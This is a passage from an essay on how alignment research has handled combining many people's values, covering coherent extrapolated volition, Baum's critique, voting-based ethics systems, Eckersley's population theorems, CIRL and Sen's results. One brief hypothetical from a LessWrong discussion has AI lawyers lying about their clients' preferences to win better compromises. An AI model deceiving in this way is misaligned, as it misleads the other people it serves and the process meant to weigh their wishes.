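In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010), Nick Tarleton argued that CEV was a better approach to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, than programming in a moral theory. Tarleton also listed parts of the proposal that nobody had yet specified.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, ask you for a set of moral principles, and enforce them literally throughout the universe for ever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one blissful experience. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone.

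Telling the genie to satisfy people's desires fails because desires conflict, and the genie might end the conflict by rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground. This would even meet the Pareto condition, judged by people's new preferences. A rule for combining preferences therefore has to specify which version of people it starts from, as Mennen did by assuming that preferences were fixed.

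People often don't know what they want, so they can't just tell the machine. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. When researchers secretly swapped the photographs, few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that extrapolating people's values would remove contradictions within each person's values and make different people's values more alike. If Johnny wants to worship Jesus, Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. But they would not necessarily gain a shared goal, and may still disagree about, for example, what to do with the church and the mosque.

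The paper ends with open questions, including whose values to extrapolate and how far they would converge. Muehlhauser and Helm call the clause about growing up together "especially vulnerable". They mention in passing that comparing utilities between people is difficult. But when they divide up the remaining research, they ask economists to help find out what each person wants and don't assign anyone to work on combining the answers.

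### Goertzel's alternatives

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked on the open-source project OpenCog, objected to extrapolation itself. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) adapts Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who wants to kill Steve but would repudiate that wish, by changing the murder to a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy, but the AI finds that she reminds him of his mother and that he hopes to outgrow lust one day. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred's volition doesn't include marrying her. Goertzel wrote that he would be extremely wary of any being that told him such a conclusion was what he really wanted.

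Yudkowsky's essay contains part of an answer, since humanity may have no shared wish about Fred's marriage for CEV to act on. But Goertzel also thought that growing out of one's illusions is part of being human, and he worried that an AI would take this away by working out the end result and building a world around it.

His alternative, *coherent aggregated volition*, summarises the goals and beliefs that people already have. The AI looks for one set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and, on average, similar to people's own.

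Even "on average" could mean several things. Suppose two people want a room at 18 degrees and a third wants 24. An AI that minimises the average distance from their wishes would choose 18. If it squares the distances before averaging them, it would choose 20, and if it raises them to a very high power, it would choose nearly 21. Higher powers give less weight to the majority and more to whoever is furthest from getting their wish.

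Goertzel was happy to leave such choices open and expected different groups to argue about them. He suspected that CEV would involve just as many choices if it were described as precisely as his own proposal. That seems right, since even a simple formula for Yudkowsky's rule contains several numbers that somebody has to choose.

He also had some evidence that improving a set of beliefs step by step can produce a very different set. When his reasoning software repaired inconsistent beliefs one at a time, the result was sometimes far from the original set, even though a consistent set was close by. For example, someone might accept the first of four claims and reject the rest, when the four must be all true or all false. Changing their opinion of each claim in turn to match their opinion of the one before would reverse three opinions, when reversing the first would have been enough.

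Staying close to people's present values also has a drawback, because values that few people hold may be left out. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) gives the example of Bob, who often wants to kill all Martians but hopes to become nonviolent. CEV would leave out his desire because of that hope. Aggregated volition would leave it out because few people share it and it doesn't fit a compact summary of human values. This protects the Martians from Bob, but the same method might also leave out the wish to protect Martians if only a few people had it.

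By then Goertzel preferred the name *coherent blended volition*, because readers had taken "aggregated" to mean averaging. He and Pitt now wanted people to do most of the blending themselves, with help from technology. Their model was a method used to help end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents explore possible futures together in detail. Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to expect extrapolated wishes to converge, and thought it would be easier to build tools for this kind of discussion than software that extrapolates wishes well.

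Participants in such a discussion can at least object if someone misrepresents them. But Goertzel and Pitt say that everybody has to agree that the blend captures enough of their view. If this means literally everybody, each person has a veto; otherwise, someone has to decide how many objectors the others may ignore. Alignment writers knew of both versions, *Coherent Aggregated Volition* and *Coherent Blended Volition*, which have their own entries in LessWrong's wiki.

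### A utilitarian who didn't want humanity's values

People often asked Brian Tomasik, a utilitarian who gives far more weight to suffering than to happiness, why CEV wouldn't take care of problems like wild animal suffering. He wrote *CEV: a utilitarian critique* in response, and it appeared on LessWrong around January 2013.

Tomasik thought CEV would almost certainly never happen, because armies and companies would build AI that served their own interests. He also didn't want it to happen, because some people would like to spread life through the universe however much suffering that involves, and others believe that sinners should burn for ever. Better information might change some of these views, but he expected others to persist however much people thought about them, as disagreement about abortion seems to. He wrote that "Humanity's values are not my values", and he was willing to extrapolate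 only his own.

He also considered it arbitrary to include living humans and leave out animals, the dead and people who might have been born. The AI could not correct for everything that had shaped the electorate, because an attempt to undo every unfair influence on who exists would have no obvious place to stop. For example, there are many Catholics partly because their church discouraged birth control, and there are no dinosaurs because an asteroid hit the Earth.

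One commenter replied that people who want others tortured don't want it nearly as much as the victims want to avoid it. This difference protects the victims only if the AI compares the strength of different people's wishes, and it doesn't protect victims who have no say, which is Tomasik's point about animals. Another commenter argued, more convincingly, that excluding some values from the start gives everyone a reason to build an AI first. The resulting race could do more harm than almost any small difference in values.

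This argument's strength depends on what you expect to happen if you don't cooperate. If losing the race would give a group nothing, and it has a 1% chance of winning, it should accept any compromise that gives it more than 1% of what it wants. But Tomasik thought that a universe of paperclips might contain less suffering than one run by humans, so he had less to fear from a failure to agree than most people did. In an update covering 2013 and 2014, he nevertheless said he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems, although he was still worried about the conclusions CEV might lead to.

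### Decisions that designers can't delegate

The most systematic criticism came from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020, accepted September 2017) examined any plan to have an AI act on society's combined ethical views. This includes CEV and "bottom-up" ethics, in which a machine picks up its values from the people around it, somewhat as a child does. Baum found it remarkable that neither literature had discussed social choice at any length. Searching Google Scholar, he found one exception, a brief discussion by Tarleton. He did not find the LessWrong threads on Arrow and Harsanyi.

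Baum suggests several reasons why designers might want an AI to follow society. They might expect a crowd to choose better than an individual, but that requires a standard for what is better, and taking that standard from the crowd would be circular. They might believe that people should have a say in whatever affects them. Or they might prefer not to think about ethics and hope that society will do it for them.

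Baum answers that they can't avoid it, because they first have to decide three things:

- *Standing*: whose views count.
- *Measurement*: how the AI finds out what those views are.
- *Aggregation*: how it combines them.

The AI could revisit these decisions later, but its new decisions would depend on how the designers set it up. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote among men.

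Standing, the question of whose values count, already matters for self-driving cars. A car that learns from its passengers will tend to drive fast, although everyone else has to live with the pollution. One study found that the energy such cars use per mile varies by 13% depending on how they are programmed. Most elections exclude children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity. Robots that learn only from farm managers might treat farm animals even worse than people do. AIs with standing could outvote everyone else by copying themselves, but excluding them for that reason reminds Baum of apartheid, under which a white minority denied the vote to a black majority.

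Arbital's case for leaving out animals was that if we ought to care about them, our extrapolated wishes will show it. Baum's evidence gives little reason to rely on the same argument for future generations. Across 41 studies, people discounted future gains and losses at annual rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit ten years from now counts almost twice as much as the same benefit today, while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing.

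Those studies also show that measurement matters, since part of the variation seems to come from how researchers asked their questions. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. If the car watches her drive, it will learn to speed, and if it asks how she thinks she should drive, it will learn to save energy, though either preference could be considered her true view.

Muehlhauser and Helm would have the AI work out what a person would want on reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful thought that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out, and he probably didn't think so before he became a philosopher. A defender of CEV can reply that one person's unusual conclusion wouldn't cohere with everybody else's. This reply works if Benatar is an outlier, but as Baum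 says, nobody knows how common such cases would be.

On **aggregation**, Baum uses Condorcet's cycle. Measuring how strongly people feel could break the cycle, but some people have values they won't trade for anything. If one person absolutely forbids heavy pollution and another absolutely forbids any limit on driving, the AI might find two conflicting preferences that are both infinitely strong. One reader who recommended the paper online thought this went too far, because people's choices show that their preferences aren't infinitely strong. For example, someone who wouldn't accept any pollution for any benefit could never take a bus.

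Baum's argument requires only that several reasonable procedures exist and lead to different results, so he doesn't need Arrow's theorem and doesn't use it. The argument proves that designers can't avoid ethical decisions, but not that asking society is no better than choosing a moral theory. If designers have three options for each of Baum's three decisions, there are 27 combinations. By the measure Yudkowsky used for the programmers' influence, picking one takes about 4.8 bits, far less than writing out a complete moral code. Baum accepts that consulting society reduces how far designers impose their own views. His best answer is that one of those bits might determine whether future generations count, which could matter more than everything the AI learns from people afterwards.

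*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* was linked on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, with the description "challenging CEV-like approaches". The reader who had objected to infinite preferences also thought programmers shouldn't decide directly whose values count, but could use an improvised process to find out. Baum's argument applies to that process too, though a process that can correct its mistakes is less dangerous than a fixed answer.

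Baum later took up another problem that LessWrong users had discussed. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he warned that people could influence an AI that combines society's values by changing society first, even through fertility policy or genocide. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reached a conclusion close to his earlier one. They argue that combining people's views can't replace weighing moral considerations against each other, and only moves that weighing somewhere else, often where it is hard to see.

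### Voting on moral dilemmas

While Baum was describing these decisions, computer scientists were building systems that made them. In 2017 Vincent Conitzer and four colleagues published a paper on how AI systems could make moral decisions, partly by learning from human judgments. In later lecture slides, Conitzer (2023) explains that if a system predicts that people will disagree, its designers face new questions of social choice. He also mentions the objection that a machine learning from people can at best match current human morality. He replies that it might do better than any individual, because voting cancels out individual mistakes.

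Majority voting can work well when a question has a right answer. If 101 people each judge correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if Ana wants a clinic and Ben wants a park, neither is mistaken, so there are no errors for voting to cancel out.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system using answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors accidents in which a self-driving car had to kill one of two groups and asked them to choose. The system learned a model of each person's preferences, with weights for features such as the number of people in each group and whether they were crossing legally. It then averaged everyone's weights into a single model. In a new dilemma, it chose the option that this model scored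 highest, so no vote was needed at the time.

Averaging the weights amounts to adding up people's utilities, so the system needs a common scale, which it gets from how consistently people choose. In the standard version of such a model, if someone would pick one option over another 98% of the time, their utilities for the two differ by 2. If someone else would pick the other option 69% of the time, theirs differ by 0.5. One decisive person therefore outweighs three hesitant people who disagree with them. People may hesitate because they don't care, but also because they take both sides seriously.

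A single averaged model can't show a majority cycle, even when one exists among the people whose values it averages. If the system averaged Ana's, Ben's and Chandra's utilities on the 0-to-1 scale, it would choose the park, and the result wouldn't show that two of the three prefer the clinic to the park.

By 2017 it was feasible to combine the moral preferences of over a million people, at least for a narrow kind of choice between a few options. The system didn't answer Baum's questions about standing, because the visitors to a website aren't a representative sample of everyone who might be in an accident. Alignment researchers and voting theorists later worked on such questions together. In *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), Conitzer, Russell and several colleagues argued that developers who combine people's feedback on language models should use social choice theory to avoid naive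 mistakes.

### Objectives that stay uncertain

Peter Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought that discussions of self-driving cars paid far too much attention to such dilemmas, because a car that could foresee one accurately could usually have avoided it. He was more concerned about systems that allocate medical care, advise courts or control weapons, whose decisions affect how long people live and who is born. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), he argued that these systems shouldn't have an objective that ranks every possible outcome.

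Eckersley didn't base this on Arrow's theorem, which he thought might not apply to AI because it depends on different people's preferences being incomparable and on "incentive compatibility", meaning that people have no reason to lie. The first point is fair, since allowing comparisons between people can get around the theorem. But honesty is the subject of a different result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Arrow's theorem would still apply to an AI that read everyone's mind perfectly, if it used only their rankings.

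He relied instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. The simplest of them concerns four populations like these:

| | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 |
| B | 1 million people at 101, and 1 billion at 1 |
| C | 1.001 billion people at 2 |
| D | 1.001 billion people at 3 |

B seems at least as good as A, because the original people are better off and the new people have lives worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it removes an enormous inequality and raises the average. D is better than C, because everyone in it is better off. But many people think A is at least as good as D, because a million wonderful lives are worth more than any number of lives that are barely worth living. These four judgments form a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy them all. An AI that maximises total welfare rejects the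 last judgment and picks D, while one that maximises average welfare rejects the first and picks A.

Eckersley considers several ways around the theorem. One is to give up one of the judgments, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. Learning from human feedback doesn't help if the machine still learns a complete ranking. It might even resolve the conflict unfairly, because pooling the preferences of people who exist now could neglect people who don't exist yet. He also rejects a parliament of moral theories as a solution, though the theorem doesn't directly cover a parliament that chooses between options without ranking them all.

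He himself proposes that the machine should leave some comparisons open. He proves that it must be unsure about at least two of the judgments in such a circle. If it were unsure only about how A compares with D, the other three judgments would imply that D is better. It could, for example, leave open both whether B is at least as good as A and whether A is at least as good as D.

Alternatively, the machine could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four judgments, so the judgments' chances of being wrong add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them has a 25% chance or more of being wrong.

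Eckersley admits that it is hard to say what a machine should do when it is unsure which option is better. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a better option, but none of these is ideal. Choosing at random can leave it with a plan that it ranks below the one it started with. Suppose the machine is planning a colony and its current plan is D. It is unsure how D compares with A, so it may switch to A. It is also unsure how A compares with B, so it may then switch to B. But it is certain that D is better than B, because D is better than C and C is at least as good as B. To prevent this, the machine would have to remember the plans it has given up and refuse any plan worse than one of them.

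So the theorem supports a narrower conclusion than Eckersley's. It shows that any complete ranking of populations conflicts with something many people believe, but it doesn't show that a machine with an incomplete ranking will act better. It also doesn't apply to decisions that don't change who exists, like what Ana, Ben and Chandra should build. Eckersley conjectured that other competing goals, such as freedom and knowledge, lead to similar theorems.

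Alignment researchers were already interested in machines that are uncertain, but mostly in machines that are uncertain about what people want. In Russell's proposal, that uncertainty shrinks as the machine learns people's preferences. The uncertainty Eckersley proposed would remain even if the machine knew those preferences completely.

### Principles that people could accept as fair

Baum had shown that designers need a reason for the procedure they choose, but people who disagree about values may not accept the same reason. By 2020 some philosophers were therefore looking for AI principles that people could accept as fair despite their disagreements, instead of asking which values were correct. They could draw on two ideas from the political philosopher John Rawls.

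One approach is an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles that people support for different reasons. For example, a Christian and an atheist may both want freedom of worship. Human rights are a natural candidate, and they would give a minority the protection that Yudkowsky refused to build into CEV. But like the Pareto condition, they rule out some terrible options and do not settle the choice among the clinic, the park and housing.

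Rawls's other idea is to choose principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which person you will be. This does lead to a choice, but not always the same one. In the earlier example with two people, Harsanyi would toss the coin that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing, while Rawls would give them 4 each to protect whoever is worst off. People who agreed to decide behind the veil would still have to agree on how much risk to take and whether to include future generations and animals behind it.

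## Why most alignment work did without social choice theory

Seth Baum found that writers on machine ethics hardly ever discussed social choice. The main alignment research agendas written before 2020 hardly ever discuss it either, although some of the researchers who wrote them used social choice theory elsewhere.

### What the research agendas cite

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, announced in December 2014, cites nothing by Arrow, Sen, Gibbard or Harsanyi. It does cite decades of academic work on how a single agent should choose, including Abraham Wald's from 1939 and David Lewis's from 1981. It refers readers to William MacAskill's doctoral thesis for how to act when you are unsure what you ought to do.

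MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on subjects such as decision theory and how a machine can reason about a smarter successor. Only Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) is mainly about what a machine should value. Soares calls it "a crucial question" whether a system could act for all of humanity and not only its operators, but says the paper touches on this only briefly.

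The following year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five practical problems that researchers could start experimenting on, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over vases. None of its 170 references is a work of social choice theory. The closest are a few papers on combining answers from many people, where a disagreement means that somebody has made a mistake. The researchers had read some economics, though, since they recommend several methods from econometrics.

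In the same month, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal definition of the value alignment problem. It cites economists on how an employer can get an employee to serve the employer's interests, but nobody on how to serve several people who disagree. Paul Christiano's short 2018 essay on what "alignment" means doesn't mention social choice either.

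Elsewhere, alignment researchers were using the theory. LessWrong users had argued about Arrow's theorem since 2011 and Harsanyi's since 2013, and Armstrong and his colleagues at Oxford had spent years on common scales for utility. Critch, Taylor, Yudkowsky and a fourth researcher wrote MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), which asks how to keep a system's behaviour in line with "the interests of the operators". A year later, Critch used Harsanyi's theorem in his work on principals who disagree. Ignorance therefore can't fully explain why combining values was left off the main lists of research problems, since plenty of people in these circles knew the problem had a literature.

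### A goal that nobody knew how to install

Yudkowsky began his 2004 essay by dividing the work into three problems. He thought keeping a well-specified goal fixed while an AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. The hard part was designing a framework for goals that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was about midway between the two in difficulty.

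To illustrate how training could miss its intended goal, Yudkowsky imagined an AI trained to make humans smile that filled the solar system with tiny smiley faces. If that is the likely result, it doesn't matter whether the programmers meant the AI to follow the majority or a weighted sum of people's values. Yudkowsky compared arguing about which goal to give an AI to planning the party after a revolution that nobody had yet won.

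He also thought the subject was dangerously entertaining. As an experiment, he banned members of the SL4 mailing list from arguing about what CEV would output, or what kind of world it would create, unless they donated to the Singularity Institute:

- $10 to argue for 48 hours
- $50 for a month
- $200 for a year
- $1,000 for a free pass until the Singularity

Past donations counted toward the fee. Pointing out a problem or discussing the technical side was free, but anyone who tried to disguise speculation as a problem by adding "which could be a problem if" would be charged.

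The policy on speculation about results probably explains little about why most alignment work did without social choice theory. A rule for combining wishes is part of the procedure, not a result, and Yudkowsky told readers to concentrate on structure instead of content. Wei Dai also posted his objection to weighted sums on the same list in 2008.

The attitude behind the policy outlasted it. In a footnote to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a machine might serve its operators, all humans or all sapient creatures, but argue that it will have to learn values whichever is right, so one can work on the learning first. They also wanted problems that were "uncrowded" and that nobody would solve in the ordinary course of building AI. Economists had worked for decades on how to combine preferences, so that problem would have looked like one to leave to others.

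Difficulty alone can't explain what MIRI chose to work on. In 2004 Yudkowsky ranked choosing a machine's goal as harder than keeping that goal fixed. Ten years later, MIRI's agenda had a whole section on how a self-modifying machine can trust its successor, but none on whose values to use. By then, keeping the goal fixed had turned out to be hard, because a machine that relies on formal proofs runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem when it tries to verify a successor that reasons in the same way.

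Yudkowsky had also warned against neglecting the choice of goal. He wrote that you can fail just as easily on the last step as on the first, and that most successful revolutions fail at being nice.

### Disagreement as something to remove

Social choice theorists start with people who disagree and ask what the group should do. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would first remove much of the disagreement. He did not want an AI to handle the rest by forcing incoherent wishes into a compromise, which he wrote would be "fighting alligators instead of draining the swamp". Arrow's conditions require a rule to return a ranking whatever people want, but Yudkowsky would have considered it a defect to always return an answer.

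When he did need a rule, he used the most familiar one, majority vote. A reader suggested that a few unusually wise people might have better wishes than everybody else. He replied that he strongly disliked weighting people by wisdom and kindness, and that deciding how to judge those qualities would take a majority vote of extrapolated volitions anyway. He didn't say what should happen if there were three definitions of wisdom and majorities preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

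Yudkowsky put more effort into deciding whom to include. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build the first superintelligence and were afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen, so they tell him to extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world, and then they take their own advice. This is a clever argument for including everybody, but it doesn't show how to combine their wishes.

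Some readers thought this second question hardly mattered. When a LessWrong user asked how CEV got around the impossibility results, another pointed to Yudkowsky's view that any of several good outcomes would be acceptable. The first user still worried that a crude rule might combine two moral outlooks into an immoral one.

Faith in extrapolation can explain only part of the neglect. Yudkowsky described a selfish 80% who stay selfish after extrapolation, so he knew that serious conflict might remain. By 2014, MIRI's researchers thought the problems of formalising extrapolation were still largely philosophical rather than technical. Amodei and colleagues wanted to run experiments on existing kinds of machine learning system, and none of the problems they chose involved extrapolated volition.

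### Utilities instead of rankings

Alignment researchers usually describe what people want with numbers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces this habit to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory, and notes that preferences are often called "reward" or "utility". Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so anyone who starts with utilities can easily conclude that it doesn't apply to their work. Wei Dai made a similar point in 2011, when he doubted that many people saw the theorem as the main obstacle to combining preferences.

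This is a fair reason to spend less time on Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't justify ignoring social choice theory, which also deals with utilities, as Mennen's use of Harsanyi's theorem shows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used numerical utilities, but they mention maximising a group's "collective utility" without saying how to define it.

### One human and one machine

The formal work left out social choice theory for a simpler reason, which is that its models contain only one person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a machine should align its values with those of "the humans in its environment", but they define the problem as a game between one human and one robot. Both players are rewarded according to what the human wants, and only the human knows what that is, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning.

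In the example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49. Two staples are then worth 1.02 to the human, while one of each item is worth 1. But if the human makes two staples, the robot will infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. So the human does better to give up 0.02 to teach the robot.

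Once the robot has learned *θ* for one person, it knows what to do. If we add a second person, it also needs a rule for combining their utilities, even if it knows exactly what both of them want. Suppose *θ* is 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben. If the robot adds up their utilities, a paperclip and a staple are each worth 1 in total, so it makes 50 of each. If Ana's utilities count double, a paperclip is worth 1.9 and a staple 1.1, so it makes 90 paperclips.

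Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the machine's lack of information, because if we could describe the correct reward function, we could program it in. For Ana and Ben, no correct reward function exists until somebody chooses their weights. The paper suggests extending the game to a group of humans with competing objectives. But two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) still modeled only one human. It presented a much faster way to solve the same game and no longer had to assume that the human is rational.

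Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where "a human designer" had some objective in mind and the system produced harmful, unexpected results. By this definition, a cleaning robot that does exactly what its designer wanted but bothers half the people in the office hasn't had an accident. They come closest to the problem of conflicting values when they discuss side effects. They write that a machine would ideally understand everyone around it and avoid harming their interests, and that it doesn't need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. They then turn to the game with one human, without discussing side effects that some people like and others hate.

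In 2018 Christiano defined alignment in terms of a single operator. An AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, as long as the assistant was trying to please them. Christiano explicitly left out the problem of working out which thing is right. If Ana and Ben share a machine, this definition doesn't specify what the machine should try to do until somebody has combined their wishes.

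Wei Dai objected that this narrow meaning moved crucial problems, such as helping people understand their own values, out of "alignment". Dai added that listeners who knew the older, broader meaning would misunderstand a claim that alignment was the most urgent problem. Christiano replied that these were different problems and he wanted to be able to discuss them separately. But he agreed that it was bad to use a definition to suggest that some research mattered less, and he regretted having written that the problems he left out were much less urgent.

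A good reason to start with one person is that a machine that can't do what Ana wants can't serve both her and Ben. In a later LessWrong discussion, one researcher called alignment with many users an important problem but thought it reasonable to solve the single-user case first.

To deal with users who misreport what they want, the same researcher suggested giving each person an AI lawyer to argue for them, since nobody would need to lie to their own lawyer. A commenter answered that the lawyers would lie instead, for example by claiming that their client would rather die than accept a tolerable compromise, to get a better one. A method that works because one person wants to teach the machine may therefore fail when several people compete to influence it.

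Developers can also combine values without meaning to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that a single model trained on many people's choices as though they came from one person in effect combines them with Borda's points system. That system may be reasonable, but the developers have not deliberately chosen it. In the earlier example of five people, the model would rate the park highest, although three of them prefer the clinic.

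### Two fields that seldom met

Computer scientists who study voting have held their own workshop every two years since 2006. Many of them belong to the AI community, but in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), Conitzer, Russell and their colleagues wrote that there had not been much work connecting this research to the alignment of modern AI systems. Amodei and colleagues' list of other communities with related concerns included engineers who verify aircraft collision-avoidance systems, but nobody who studies collective decisions.

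The separation worked in both directions, since Baum's academic search had missed the LessWrong threads.

But separate training doesn't stop researchers from borrowing from other fields, and Russell's papers are good evidence of this. In 2016 he and his colleagues modelled one human and cited economists on the relationship between one employer and one employee. In 2017 he and Critch modelled two principals and cited Harsanyi and Nash. In 2020 he and colleagues modelled several people who might mislead a robot, and they used Gibbard's theorem. The economics they drew on changed with the number of people in the model. This suggests that social choice theory stayed out of the technical work more because researchers modelled only one human than because the fields were far apart.

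Models with several humans are now much more common. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider how a machine should act for people with different reward functions, and adapt voting rules such as approval voting. Buening and colleagues' 2025 work on dishonest labellers starts from the fact that many people train one language model. Social choice theory is also now taught in a Stanford course text on learning from human preferences. Its chapter *Aggregation* covers Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and connects Borda's voting system to direct preference optimization, a method of training language models on people's choices. The slides for the next chapter, in *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, cover the question of whose preferences a system should learn. They include a warning that technical decisions, such as how to select the next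 question, also determine which people get asked.

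## Results in social choice theory that bore on the proposals

Alignment writers who used social choice theory before 2020 mostly argued about Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems. Results about rights, comparisons between people, and when majorities give a consistent answer applied at least as directly to their proposals.

### Rights over oneself

In 2004, a reader pressed Yudkowsky about inalienable rights. He asked whether the reader would want a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over them, and the reader answered, "Not over me, but over themselves". Yudkowsky replied that this would mean building the AI around individuals from the start, an approach he had rejected. He said the extrapolated majority would have to decide on rights, and he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten himself. But he also predicted that the majority would later say genuine rights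 should never have depended on a vote.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that people's rights over their own private matters can conflict with the Pareto condition, which requires a rule to respect unanimous preferences, even though such rights seem to take nothing from anyone else. If a rule must work whatever people want and never produce a cycle, it can't satisfy this condition and also give even two people the final say over one private matter each.

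Sen's example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* that at most one of them will read:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

If Lewd may decide what Lewd reads, then Lewd reading the book must rank above nobody reading it. If Prude has the same right, nobody reading it must rank above Prude reading it. But Lewd and Prude both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition requires the same order, and the ranking is circular.

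Yudkowsky and his reader were arguing about majorities that overrule minorities. Sen's theorem shows that rights can also conflict with wishes that everyone shares, which are the wishes CEV relies on most. An AI with a bill of rights would sometimes have to either refuse what everyone wants or set a right aside, and so would CEV's successor if it had a bill of rights, as Yudkowsky guessed. No alignment proposal from the period seems to contain an equivalent of Sen's result.

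The conflict disappears if people aren't "meddlesome". If Lewd and Prude each cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book and nobody would mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several economists proposed limiting the problem to tolerant preferences of this kind. Extrapolation might make people more tolerant, but Yudkowsky didn't want to require tolerance. He had once opposed letting people affect each other without consent, even in the smallest way. By 2004 he thought ruling out all such effects would destroy much of human nature, including parts worth keeping. Cederborg's 2023 proposal to ignore many preferences about other people is closer to what the economists suggested.

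Other critics think Sen described rights wrongly. On one view, a right lets you choose what you do but doesn't determine how society ranks the results. This seems a better account of rights, but it doesn't remove the conflict between rights and shared preferences. If both people exercise their rights, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred the reverse. They could agree that Prude will read it so that Lewd won't. An AI that protected their rights would then have to decide whether people may give up their rights by agreement.

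### Comparing levels and comparing gains

Also in 1970, Sen worked out which interpersonal comparisons different rules require. One kind compares *levels*, as in "Ana is better off with the clinic than Ben is with the park". Another compares *units*, as in "Ana would gain twice as much from the change as Ben would lose". We can make either kind without the other.

Suppose an AI has to choose between two options for Ana and Ben:

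| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 3 |

An AI that adds up utilities picks X, and one that helps whoever is worst off picks Y. If we can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of utility, the zero point of Ben's scale is arbitrary, so we can add 10 to both his numbers. The totals become 20 for X and 17 for Y, so the first AI still picks X. But the lowest utilities become 9 for X and 4 for Y, so the second AI switches to X.

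If we can compare only levels, we can replace Ana's 9 with a 5, because the four numbers stay in the same order. The AI that helps the worst off still picks Y. But the totals become 6 and 7, so the AI that adds up utilities switches to Y.

These are the main cases:

| What we know | Rules that meet Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|
| Rankings only | none |
| How strongly each person prefers things, with no comparison between people | none |
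| Levels across people | help the worst off |
| How strongly each person prefers things, and units across people | add up utilities |
| All of these | either rule, or a mixture |

Sen's classification could have shortened the 2011 LessWrong argument about neuroscience. Even if brains record how strongly each person prefers things, as Muehlhauser argued, this information moves the AI only from the first row of the table to the second, because it doesn't provide a common unit for comparing different people's preferences. Wei Dai pointed out the lack of such a unit, but didn't use Sen's classification.

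Comparisons of utility levels between people got less attention. In Mennen's 2013 example with three outcomes, an AI that maximises the smaller of two people's utilities chooses B over C, which gives the first person 4 and the second 0. If we add 5 to all of the second person's utilities, which the vNM axioms allow, the same AI chooses C. Mennen's argument for a weighted sum doesn't require comparing levels, but anyone who wants an AI to protect the worst off has to say how to compare them.

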